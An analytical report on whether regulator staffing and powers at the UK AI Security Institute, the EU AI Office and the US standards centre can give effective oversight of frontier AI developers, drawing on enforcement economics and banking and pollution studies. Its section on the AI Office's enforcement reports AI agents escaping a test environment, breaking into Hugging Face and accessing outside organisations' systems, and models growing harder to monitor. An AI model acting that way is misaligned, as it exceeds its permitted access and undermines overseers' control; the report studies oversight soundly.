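# Can regulator staffing give effective oversight of frontier AI developers?

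## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and with how many people

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2023, Britain and the United States each founded a government body to test such models. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, which puts duties on developers and makes the European Commission responsible for enforcing them. Several American states have since passed their own laws. A few hundred officials do this work, while the companies they oversee employ thousands of people, spend tens of billions of dollars and hold most of the technical information about their new models.

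Oversight means finding out what an organisation does and being able to change it. It is effective when it makes the developer act more safely than it otherwise would. This is a demanding test, because fixes the company would have made anyway do not count. A regulator's capacity is its staff, skill, money and computing power. Its legal powers are what the law lets it demand, order or punish. Calling a regulator "strong" or "weak" tends to obscure this distinction, but a regulator can have plenty of one and little of the other, and the remedies differ. More hiring does not help if a company may refuse testers access, and an office with nobody to read the answers it is already entitled to needs staff rather than a new statute.

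### London, Brussels and Washington

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before and after release but has no enforcement powers. It reports more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. A Bloomberg column that Mint carried in September 2026 gives the same staff and budget figures, and adds that AISI has no policing power and deals with the companies on a voluntary basis. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million but gives no period, so the annual amount is unknown.

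Staff without powers still achieve something. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by its American counterpart. Ministers also listen to AISI. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the institute believes AI capabilities could outpace the ability to control them (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). But the testers work at the developers' invitation, and the developers decide what to do with the findings.

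The AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their products. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). A staff shortage at the AI Office therefore affects oversight of these models across the whole EU.

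Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. The figures come from an answer that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave to a member of the European Parliament. In August 2026, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* quoted a Commission official's total of about 145 and an estimate by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet that only about 35 supervise the most powerful models. Touzet's estimate probably does not conflict with Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit, since the unit will include managers and some people who work on other things. A fair reading of both is that 35 to 40 people supervise the most powerful models.

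*EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (Nair, 2026) gives a lower total of 125, which is most likely an older count. It also reports that the office was recruiting about 40 contract staff, with applications due by 8 September. The posts were for lawyers and operations staff as well as technologists, so filling every one would not double the safety unit.

The American body has little capacity and no power over the developers. It is part of the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reports of its budget range from $10 million to $15 million. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives $10 million, which is what Congress appropriates. IFP, a Washington think tank, gets $15 million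 by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Both figures are right for fiscal 2026, but that year ended on 30 September, so $10 million is the better current figure.

The choice of figure also explains why some journalists report that AISI has eight times as much money as CAISI and others report six times. CAISI's appropriation had not changed in three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But the White House has asked for $27 million for 2027, and a bill before the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year.

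Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, but CAISI has fewer than a third as many of them as AISI. They work under an acting director, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before the Commerce Department restricted them in 2026, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision.

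California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers. Under California's law, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general handles penalties. New York's law places an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the table, a dash marks an unknown figure.

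| Body | Total staff | Staff on frontier models | Annual budget | Powers over developers | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | 140 to 145 | 35 to 40 | — | Demand information, evaluate models, order changes or withdrawal; the Commission can fine | Mid-2026 |
| AISI (UK) | Over 100 technical, plus policy and operations | Over 100 | £66m | None; tests by agreement | September 2026 |
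| CAISSI (US) | Less than a third of AISI's | — | $10m ($15m in fiscal 2026, with a loan) | None; tests by agreement | Budget November 2026; staff mid-2026 |
| Offices under the California, New York and Illinois laws | — | — | — | Set by each state; in California, incident reports and court penalties | — |

AISI's and CAISSI's budgets are small next to the revenue of a large developer. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3 per cent of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion, so its total turnover is above €300 billion. At that rate Alphabet takes in AISI's yearly budget in a little over two hours and CAISSI's in about a quarter of an hour. This comparison is crude, since Alphabet does much besides train models. The British package that contained AISI's extra £120 million allows a closer one. In it, OpenAI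 and Anthropic pledged a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost the companies less than their face value, but at face value the full pledge is larger than the sum the Treasury added to the budget of AISI, which tests their models.

### What the AI Act lets the AI Office do

The AI Office gained the power to enforce two sets of duties under the Act on 2 August 2026. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A model falls into this category if it reaches a set level of capability or if the Commission designates it. Most leading developers have signed a Code of Practice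 that explains how to comply, but Meta has refused.

Four articles supply the means of enforcement, and Christoph describes them as a ladder.

Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and information from a provider, such as its technical documentation and its reports on a model.

Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself if the information it has is insufficient, or if the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it raises an alert about systemic risk. The office may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and may demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

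Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

Article 101 sets fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for providers that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 applies the 3 per cent ceiling to those failures too. The 1 per cent tier is in Article 99 and concerns misleading answers to national authorities and certification bodies. The difference matters for a small office because a much lower fine for obstruction than for a proven breach would give a developer with something to hide a reason to obstruct.

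Much of this design saves the regulator labour. The developer has to write the answers, outside experts can run the tests, and binding commitments can spare both sides years in court. The Commission has said it will trust signatories of the Code more and send other firms more questions, which directs limited staff time to the firms that have promised least. The office's staff still have to judge whether an answer is complete, whether a test was fair and whether a promised safeguard would work. The nearest precedent is the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, which Christoph notes began with a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases.

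### What it has done since August 2026

The AI Office moved quickly at first. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the office's powers began. Nair gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler is the more reliable source because he is a lawyer whose firm represents providers. More than 30 providers received letters, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), with one track on safety and security and another on copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. If every provider replied, there would be roughly one set of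 answers for each person in the safety unit, though other units presumably read the copyright replies.

By then the office had two specific incidents to ask about. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October and that the office questioned both companies on the panel's advice. She announced the information requests at a summit in Dublin, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated them as the law's first real test. The office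 had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a secondhand account of the Euronews report.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions on Friday 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explains that it did so because it lacked an overall picture, even though both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that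 new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The office had therefore publicly used only its Article 91 power to request information from the two companies. It had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, measures under Article 93 or a fine.

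This is not slow by the Commission's own precedent. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, within months, but none of the early cases ended in a fine in the first year. Enforcement also faces a legal obstacle, because some lawyers hold that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and these agents escaped during tests. A Commission official told the press that the office will not apply the rules to the test phase, but that they do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies may well contest either reading in court, and litigation would occupy the same few dozen people.

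Their other work is growing too. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December the AI Office has shared with national authorities the job of enforcing a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, a group of civil-society organisations and researchers has urged European leaders to use the full range of enforcement measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the EU should build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, since the Act's heaviest duties rest on those declarations.

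None of this yet amounts to effective oversight as defined above. The requests have produced answers, but there is no public evidence so far that they have made OpenAI or Anthropic behave differently than the summer's embarrassing headlines alone would have.

### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on regulator staffing can still be a good one, and it is easier to judge in pieces. It holds that a public body with adequate legal powers and enough staff of the right kind can oversee frontier developers effectively, because:

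1. A small staff can deter a large organisation. Officials who cannot watch everything can still make a company of thousands act more safely, if it expects misconduct to cost more than it gains.
2. The staff can get the facts. They can overcome the information asymmetry between themselves and the developer, that is, the developer's knowledge of relevant things that they do not know.
3. The staff can understand the facts. They have the skill, time and computing power to tell a sound safety case from a hollow one.
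4. The staff will act for the public when they do understand. Neither the companies nor the politicians above them will turn them to other ends.
5. Outside boards and private auditors can fill whatever gaps remain.

Premises 1 to 4 must all hold for oversight to be effective. Officials cannot oversee developers effectively if they lack knowledge or fear the minister. Premise 5 matters only where the public staff fall short, and the other four still apply, because an auditor also has to get the facts, understand them and stay loyal to someone other than the client.

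The argument also assumes that the regulator has legal power, which hiring cannot supply. AISI could double its staff and still have no penalty to threaten developers with, so in the UK premise 1 would have to rest on publicity, ministers, or developers' wish to stay on good terms with a respected tester. EU law does provide for penalties, but it is unclear whether 35 to 40 people are enough to convince a developer that they would be enforced.

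## How a small staff can control a large organisation

Regulators usually have fewer staff than the firms they oversee, yet many firms comply. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) reports that researchers generally consider compliance with environmental rules to be high, even though inspections are infrequent and fines are small. The compliance figures may be too high, because agencies tend to record a site as compliant until somebody shows otherwise. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3 per cent of the sites listed as fully compliant with air-pollution limits really were.

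A regulator with few staff has four main ways to control a large developer. It can closely examine a sample of the developer's decisions, which takes staff who can recognise a breach. It can threaten penalties, which takes lawyers who can defend a fine in court. It can make the developer wait for approval before a step such as releasing a model, which takes enough reviewers to answer on time. Or it can put the burden of proof on the developer, so that doubt counts against the firm. Staff then do less investigation, but they have to be able to tell a weak safety argument from a strong one.

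### The deterrence condition

The standard theory of sampling and penalties comes from the economist Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumes that a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this means that if it keeps the gain from a breach and pays the penalty with some probability, the breach is no longer profitable once that probability times the penalty is at least as large as the gain.

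Becker uses a single overall probability of conviction. It is more useful here to split it in two, because more staff raise the first part and better staff raise the second:

chance of inspection × chance that the inspection finds the breach × penalty ≥ gain from the breach

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion would gain €200 million by skipping the safety tests on a new model. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would cost it €600 million. For the expected fine to match the gain, the chance that the regulator inspects the developer and discovers the skipped tests must be at least one third.

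If one inspection has a 50 per cent chance of finding a breach, the regulator must inspect two thirds of the developer's decisions. If the chance is only 20 per cent, inspecting every decision once is not enough, because the expected fine is then €120 million. Inspecting every decision twice, independently, raises the chance to 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, and the expected fine to €216 million, which is just enough. For a developer that makes 30 such decisions a year, the regulator then needs 60 inspections instead of 20.

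In practice, two looks are seldom independent, because the same missing fact can defeat both. Suppose the developer withholds the crucial test result from every inspector in 60 per cent of cases, and each inspector has an even chance of finding the breach in the other 40 per cent. One look still succeeds 20 per cent of the time, but two succeed only 30 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.75). The expected fine is then €180 million, and the breach is profitable again. A third look would raise the chance of detection to 35 per cent, enough to deter the breach, but further looks could never raise it above 40 per cent. If the developer withheld the result in more than two thirds of cases, no number of looks would deter it.

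Becker's theory also contains the best argument for a small regulator. If deterrence depends only on the probability of discovery multiplied by the penalty, society can cut the probability almost to zero, raise the fine to match and save the cost of enforcement. A tenfold fine could replace nine tenths of the inspectors. Heyes lists several practical limits on fines: statutes cap them, severe but rare penalties look capricious, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. In the example, the cap means that the chance of discovery must be at least one third to deter a developer that expects the maximum fine. If the developer expects a fine of €200 million, discovery has to be certain.

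Developers can also lower their chance of being punished by challenging fines in court or hiding breaches. Heyes quotes William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, saying that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. If a developer expects half of all fines to fail there, the chance of discovery needed to deter a breach doubles to two thirds. Firms can also spend money to make breaches harder to find. In Heyes's own model, more frequent inspections encourage this spending, while more thorough ones make it less worthwhile, which is a reason for a small office to do fewer, more thorough inspections.

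Requiring firms to report their own breaches also saves labour, because the regulator's staff don't have to detect what a firm has admitted. But the penalty for concealing a breach must be clearly worse than the penalty for the breach itself. Otherwise, as Heyes notes of several models, a harsher fine for the breach can lead firms to conceal it and leave the damage unrepaired.

### The inspection game

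The deterrence condition assumes that the inspection rate doesn't depend on what firms do. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, political scientist Tsebelis (1989) objects that inspectors respond to what they expect firms to do. He models speeding drivers and the police, then applies the result to regulated industries.

The game can use the same invented developer, with inspections that find a breach half the time. If the developer commits a breach and is inspected, it gains €200 million but faces an expected fine of €300 million, a net loss of €100 million. Suppose also that an inspection costs the regulator €1 million in staff time, and that the regulator counts an undiscovered breach as a loss of €20 million and a discovered one as no loss. Payoffs are in millions of euros.

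| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer breaches | Developer −100; regulator −11 | Developer +200; regulator −20 |
| Developer complies | Developer 0; regulator −1 | Developer 0; regulator 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies, so the regulator stops wasting money on inspections, so the developer breaches, and the regulator starts inspecting again. The only equilibrium is one in which each side acts unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

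- The regulator inspects at a rate equal to the gain from the breach divided by the expected fine: 200 ÷ 300, or two thirds.
- The developer breaches at a rate equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the expected value of what it finds: 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent.

The size of the fine affects only how often the regulator inspects. If the legislature doubles the fine to €1.2 billion, the regulator inspects one third of the time instead of two thirds, and the developer still breaches 10 per cent of the time. Tsebelis's surprising result is that a higher penalty reduces inspections but not breaches. He argues that reducing breaches requires changing the monitoring agency's payoffs. In the example, anything that halves the cost of an inspection, such as standing access to the developer's records, halves the breach rate to 5 per cent.

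Tsebelis admits that the evidence for this is indirect. It is mainly that earlier studies failed to establish that heavier penalties reduce crime, and that failure could have other causes. The result also holds only if the regulator doesn't value catching a breach more when the fine goes up. A regulator that wants headlines about record fines would keep inspecting as fines rose, and breaches would fall.

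The most important assumption is that the regulator cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) drops this assumption and lets the inspector announce its strategy first. The regulator publishes its inspection rate but keeps secret which decisions it will inspect. If it announces a rate slightly above two thirds and the developer believes it, the developer no longer gains from a breach and complies. If the fine is then doubled, a rate just above one third is enough to prevent breaches, so a higher fine again reduces the staff needed, as in Becker's model.

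Keeping to an announced inspection rate is hard because when every firm complies, inspections find nothing, and somebody will propose moving the inspectors to more productive work. Tsebelis gives much the same reason for doubting that police would keep to a higher rate. A statutory minimum and published inspection counts would make the promise more believable.

A regulator with few inspections must also avoid visibly running out of them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who spreads a limited number of visits over a set period while the inspected party counts them. Suppose the invented regulator has one visit a year, which always catches a breach in progress, and a caught developer loses a net €400 million. Von Stengel's formula then gives each month from January to November a 1 in 14 chance of the visit and December a 3 in 14 chance. The developer complies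 until the visit, then can break the rules without risk of inspection until the new year. An office that makes a new random draw for inspections every month, and may return the week after a visit, avoids this problem.

Commitment also has drawbacks. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that an enforcer sometimes does better by waiting and matching its effort to the breaches it sees. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) finds that when the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce lead to more breaches. Tsebelis's remedy of changing the agency's payoffs could therefore increase breaches if the agency also commits.

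### Watching past offenders more closely

Regulators can also get more from a small staff by using what they know about each firm. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules that agencies barely enforced. Heyes, citing Harrington, reports that in an average year Connecticut knew of about 800 violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221.

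Harrington's model, which Friesen restates, divides firms into an ordinary group and a target group. The agency inspects the target group more often and fines it more heavily. A firm enters the target group when an inspector finds a breach and can leave when an inspector finds it compliant. By complying, a firm in the target group therefore avoids a fine and also gets a chance to return to the ordinary group.

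Suppose compliance costs the invented developer €200 million a year and inspections always find a breach. In the ordinary group, the agency inspects with a probability of 10 per cent a year and does not fine a first offence. In the target group, it inspects with a probability of 20 per cent a year and fines a breach €600 million, so the expected fine is only €120 million a year. If the developer values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, then by Friesen's formulas it will comply in the target group whenever compliance costs less than about €234 million a year, as it does here. The agency inspects about once every seven and a half years on average and never collects a fine.

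The developer still breaches whenever it is in the ordinary group, which is two thirds of the time. Friesen points out that targeting gives no advantage to an agency that wants full compliance. A firm that always complies never enters the target group, so the threat of being moved there does not affect it, and the ordinary group needs the same inspection rate as it would without targeting. Partial compliance may be acceptable when a river can absorb some pollution, but it is a poor goal for the safeguards on the most dangerous models.

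The result is also fragile. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that it need not hold when the agency does not know firms' compliance costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) found that people's compliance in a laboratory experiment responded less sharply than the model predicts. Shimshack and Ward (2018) argue that it is unclear whether a regulator short of resources should punish a further breach more harshly when the offender is a frequent one.

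A past breach still helps a regulator decide where to look. In Texas, inspectors who find a violation at one plant can increase enforcement at the owner's other plants. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026) estimate that this works substantially better than treating each plant separately or not targeting at all. The method suits owners whose plants share difficulties in complying. A developer's models probably share difficulties too, because the same managers and safety teams handle them. The AI Office's extra questions for firms outside the Code of Practice are a weaker kind of targeting, because they do not depend on past breaches.

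Heyes describes a related form of bargaining. Suppose complying with each of two duties costs a firm 15 and the maximum fine for breaching either is 10, so the firm breaches both. The regulator offers to overlook one breach if the firm complies with the other duty. Refusing would cost the firm 20 in fines and accepting costs 15, so it accepts. An office that enforces both copyright and safety duties could use such deals to improve safety, but copyright holders would lose out. The deal reduces compliance if the regulator offers it to a firm that would otherwise have fulfilled both duties.

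### Approval and the burden of proof

An approval requirement makes a developer wait for permission before it acts, whereas inspections and fines leave it free to act until somebody stops it. Medicines regulators use this method, requiring a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The regulator does not have to search for the important decisions because the firm brings them, and the firm has a reason to send a complete file because an incomplete one would delay approval. Acting without permission is also much easier to prove than a badly done risk assessment. If a developer released a model to the public without approval, discovery would be almost certain, and the €600 million fine would deter any release worth less than that to the developer. Unapproved use inside the company is much easier to hide, so the regulator would still need inspections to find it.

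The drawback of requiring approval is that developers set the workload. An office that inspects a sample can fit the number of checks to its staff, but an approval office has to answer every application. Suppose five developers each bring 30 decisions a year and a team of four can review six files a year. The office would need 25 teams, or 100 people. If the law required approval only for each developer's two biggest releases a year, two teams, or eight people, would be enough. An office with a backlog will either approve files without proper review or delay harmless products, so approval can substitute for a large staff only if the law limits it to a few steps.

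The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. An agency that lists a site as compliant until somebody shows otherwise has placed the burden on itself. If the developer bears it, a missing test result counts as a failure, so the developer gains much less by withholding the result from inspectors. But reviewers still have to know that the result should exist. A developer could run ten tests and submit the two that went well, and only an experienced reviewer would ask about the other eight. Putting the burden on the developer therefore reduces the number of reviewers an agency needs more than it reduces the skill they need.

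The AI Act makes little use of either device for general-purpose models. Providers need no approval before release, and according to Christoph, the office must identify non-compliance or a serious systemic risk before it requires measures. The Act does shift part of the burden to providers, who can be punished just for giving an incomplete answer.

### Three hard cases

Fines can deter developers even though some of the possible harm from frontier models is larger than any fine they could pay, because the deterrence condition compares the fine with the developer's gain, not with the harm. A €600 million fine can stop a developer from saving €200 million on tests even if skipping them might lead to €1 trillion of damage. But the regulator has to fine the developer for skipping the tests, without waiting for a disaster. Suppose skipping them adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of that disaster and the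 developer has €50 billion in assets. If it pays only after a disaster, its expected loss is €50 million, while society's is €1 billion. The developer therefore skips the tests, because it saves €200 million by doing so.

The problem is more serious when a developer stands to gain more than the fine. If reaching some capability six months before its rivals is worth €5 billion to the developer, a €600 million fine will not deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. Hiring more inspectors cannot solve this. The law would have to allow bigger fines, punish executives personally or let the regulator stop the developer from going ahead.

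Breaches that nobody can undo are harder still. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, even a recall order cannot get the copies back. Fines can still deter such breaches, but each one that happens is permanent. At the 10 per cent breach rate in the inspection game, 30 decisions a year would produce three breaches. In von Stengel's example, a thief steals nuclear material repeatedly until there is enough for a bomb, and an inspector who arrives after the last theft is too late. For irreversible steps, approval in advance is worth the staff it requires, provided that the developer knows it is about to take one. Virkkunen's remark that companies did not always know what their agents were doing suggests that some breaches involve no decision for a regulator to deter or approve.

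Finally, a government may think a developer too important to national policy to punish. The deterrence condition must therefore include the chance that a fine follows once the regulator has found a breach. With two independent looks, the invented developer faced an expected fine of €216 million. If it believes that ministers would let the fine stand only one time in four, the expected fine falls to €54 million. If it puts the chance below one in three, even certain discovery would not deter it. Requiring approval helps a little, because an official has to sign a permission, whereas a government can drop a fine quietly, but ministers who would block a fine can also press the official to sign.

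Premise 1 is weakest here, and hiring inspectors does little to strengthen it, though an actual fine may do more. In a study of water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year, partly through its effect on the regulator's reputation with other firms. An additional inspection did much less. Frontier developers have no such example yet, so they have to guess whether the Commission would fine them.

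## What happens when the number of inspectors changes

Regulators usually send more inspectors to the firms that worry them most. Comparing closely watched firms with lightly watched ones can therefore make inspection look harmful even where it works. Better evidence comes from cases where the number of inspectors changed for a reason unrelated to the firms' conduct, such as an office move or a lottery. No such case exists yet for AI, so the evidence comes from banking, factory pollution and workplace safety.

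### The office that moved to Dallas

The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, in Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five states. Thrifts were savings banks that lent mostly to home buyers. In September 1983 the office moved to Dallas, officially for better transport links. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate, and most of the rest were clerical staff. Two field agents remained to supervise almost 500 thrifts spread over 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three thrifts.

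Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment. They compared about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the affected district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. They could do this because all federally chartered thrifts followed the same rules on lending and capital. The figures here come from an earlier draft, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*.

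Examinations per thrift fell by 28 per cent, and the real loss was greater because examiners now mostly came for part of a day instead of several days. Most of the officials the district lost were on the supervisory side. Supervisors judged whether the loans and the managers were sound, and pressed a thrift's directors to correct problems, while examiners, who worked for the head office in Washington, checked the accounts for technical compliance.

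| Measure | Change in the affected district, relative to thrifts elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Higher-risk property investments, as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and over 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | 15 to 21 per cent faster growth |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Core capital, as a share of assets | Down about 1 point |

Core capital excludes items such as goodwill, which thrifts could use to look stronger on paper. The thrifts' reported capital, their cushion against losses, grew while their core capital shrank, so an official who read only their financial reports would have thought they were becoming safer.

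Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risks raised the odds of failure by 30 per cent and caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. That is roughly $146 million for each of the 37 employees who left. The estimate is rough because it assumes that risky assets led to failure as often in this district as in others, but even a tenth of that amount per employee would far exceed a supervisor's salary.

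In early 1986 the other 11 districts lent the Dallas office 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations that year more than tripled from their 1985 level. The thrifts stopped building up extra risk when the visitors arrived, although the visitors had no prior knowledge of them. Enforcement actions rose by 76 per cent, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

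This is the best evidence that staff numbers matter, because the same firms responded both when supervisors left and when others came. Falling oil prices do not seem to explain the firms' behaviour. Thrifts in Arkansas, which had little oil, took on more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, and similar commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors, showed no such change. But the case shows what happens when supervision almost disappears, and is much weaker evidence about the effect of adding a tenth supervisor to nine. Kandrac and Schlusche also cite a 2014 study by Agarwal and others that found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient regulators were.

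Like AI developers, the thrifts were doing things they had little experience of, since Congress had let them into new kinds of lending in 1980 and 1982 and few of their managers had done it before. But officials already knew which loans were dangerous. Until 1980 their rules had required thrifts to hold capital of 3 per cent against a family mortgage, and 7 or 8 per cent against commercial property and construction loans. Nobody can yet assign such numbers to the capabilities of a new AI model. Dallas could also borrow 250 people who did the same job elsewhere, whereas the AI Office has no sister offices to borrow from.

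### Banks at the top of a small district

A regulator that already has a functioning staff may still benefit from adding more. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studied this in the Federal Reserve, which supervises American banks through 12 districts whose boundaries date from 1913. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be among the largest in one district but not in another.

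Supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014 show that this rank matters. The five or so largest banks in a district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. In the working-paper version, Hirtle and colleagues matched each of these banks with two similar ones from other districts. The top banks had an average rank of about 4, compared with about 11 for their matches.

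Between 1991 and 2014, the banks that received more supervisory attention had about 25 per cent fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings varied about 40 per cent less. The gap was widest in downturns. These banks' profits and growth were no lower, which counts against the complaint that closer supervision must slow a firm down. The bad-loan result is only weakly significant, at the 10 per cent level.

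This is weaker evidence than the Dallas case because no individual bank's supervision changed. A bank that dominates its district may differ from its matches in unmeasured ways, such as the value of its local reputation. Failures were also too rare to study, so Hirtle and colleagues measured risk by bad loans and unsteady earnings. Other researchers have found similar results using different approaches. Hirtle and colleagues cite Rezende and Wu, who found lower loan losses at banks required to have more frequent examinations, and two studies in which banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, lists several more studies of this kind.

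Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors may help by giving a bank's risk managers more influence when they disagree with the heads of its business lines. They do not test this, but the effect would matter a great deal for AI because developers have safety teams whose advice can conflict with launch dates. A supervisor who regularly asks for that advice makes it harder for executives to ignore. A few officials at each company could do this.

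The size of the effect is harder to apply to frontier developers. The study excluded the very largest banks because no similar bank elsewhere received less attention, and the largest bank left in the closely watched group had just under $100 billion in assets. Frontier developers are more like the excluded banks, since each has only a few peers, all of which attract attention.

### Random inspections in Gujarat and California

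The pollution control board of Gujarat, in western India, had too few qualified inspectors to visit factories as often as its own rules required. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomized experiment conducted with the board. According to J-PAL's account of the same title, the researchers chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants at random for extra inspections, while the other 479 were inspected as usual. Each chosen plant was visited in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another visit in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. This more than doubled the inspection rate.

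Pollution fell only slightly. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains that the plants already had equipment that would have cut their emissions sharply if they had used it. But the board punished only extreme polluters, sometimes by shutting them down, and its inspectors already knew most of those plants and visited them often. The extra visits went mostly to ordinary polluters, which the board would not have punished even if it had inspected them every day. Some plants just over the legal limit moved to just under it, but the others had little reason to change. In the deterrence condition, the experiment doubled the chance of inspection, but for most plants the chance that an inspection would lead to a penalty stayed close to zero.

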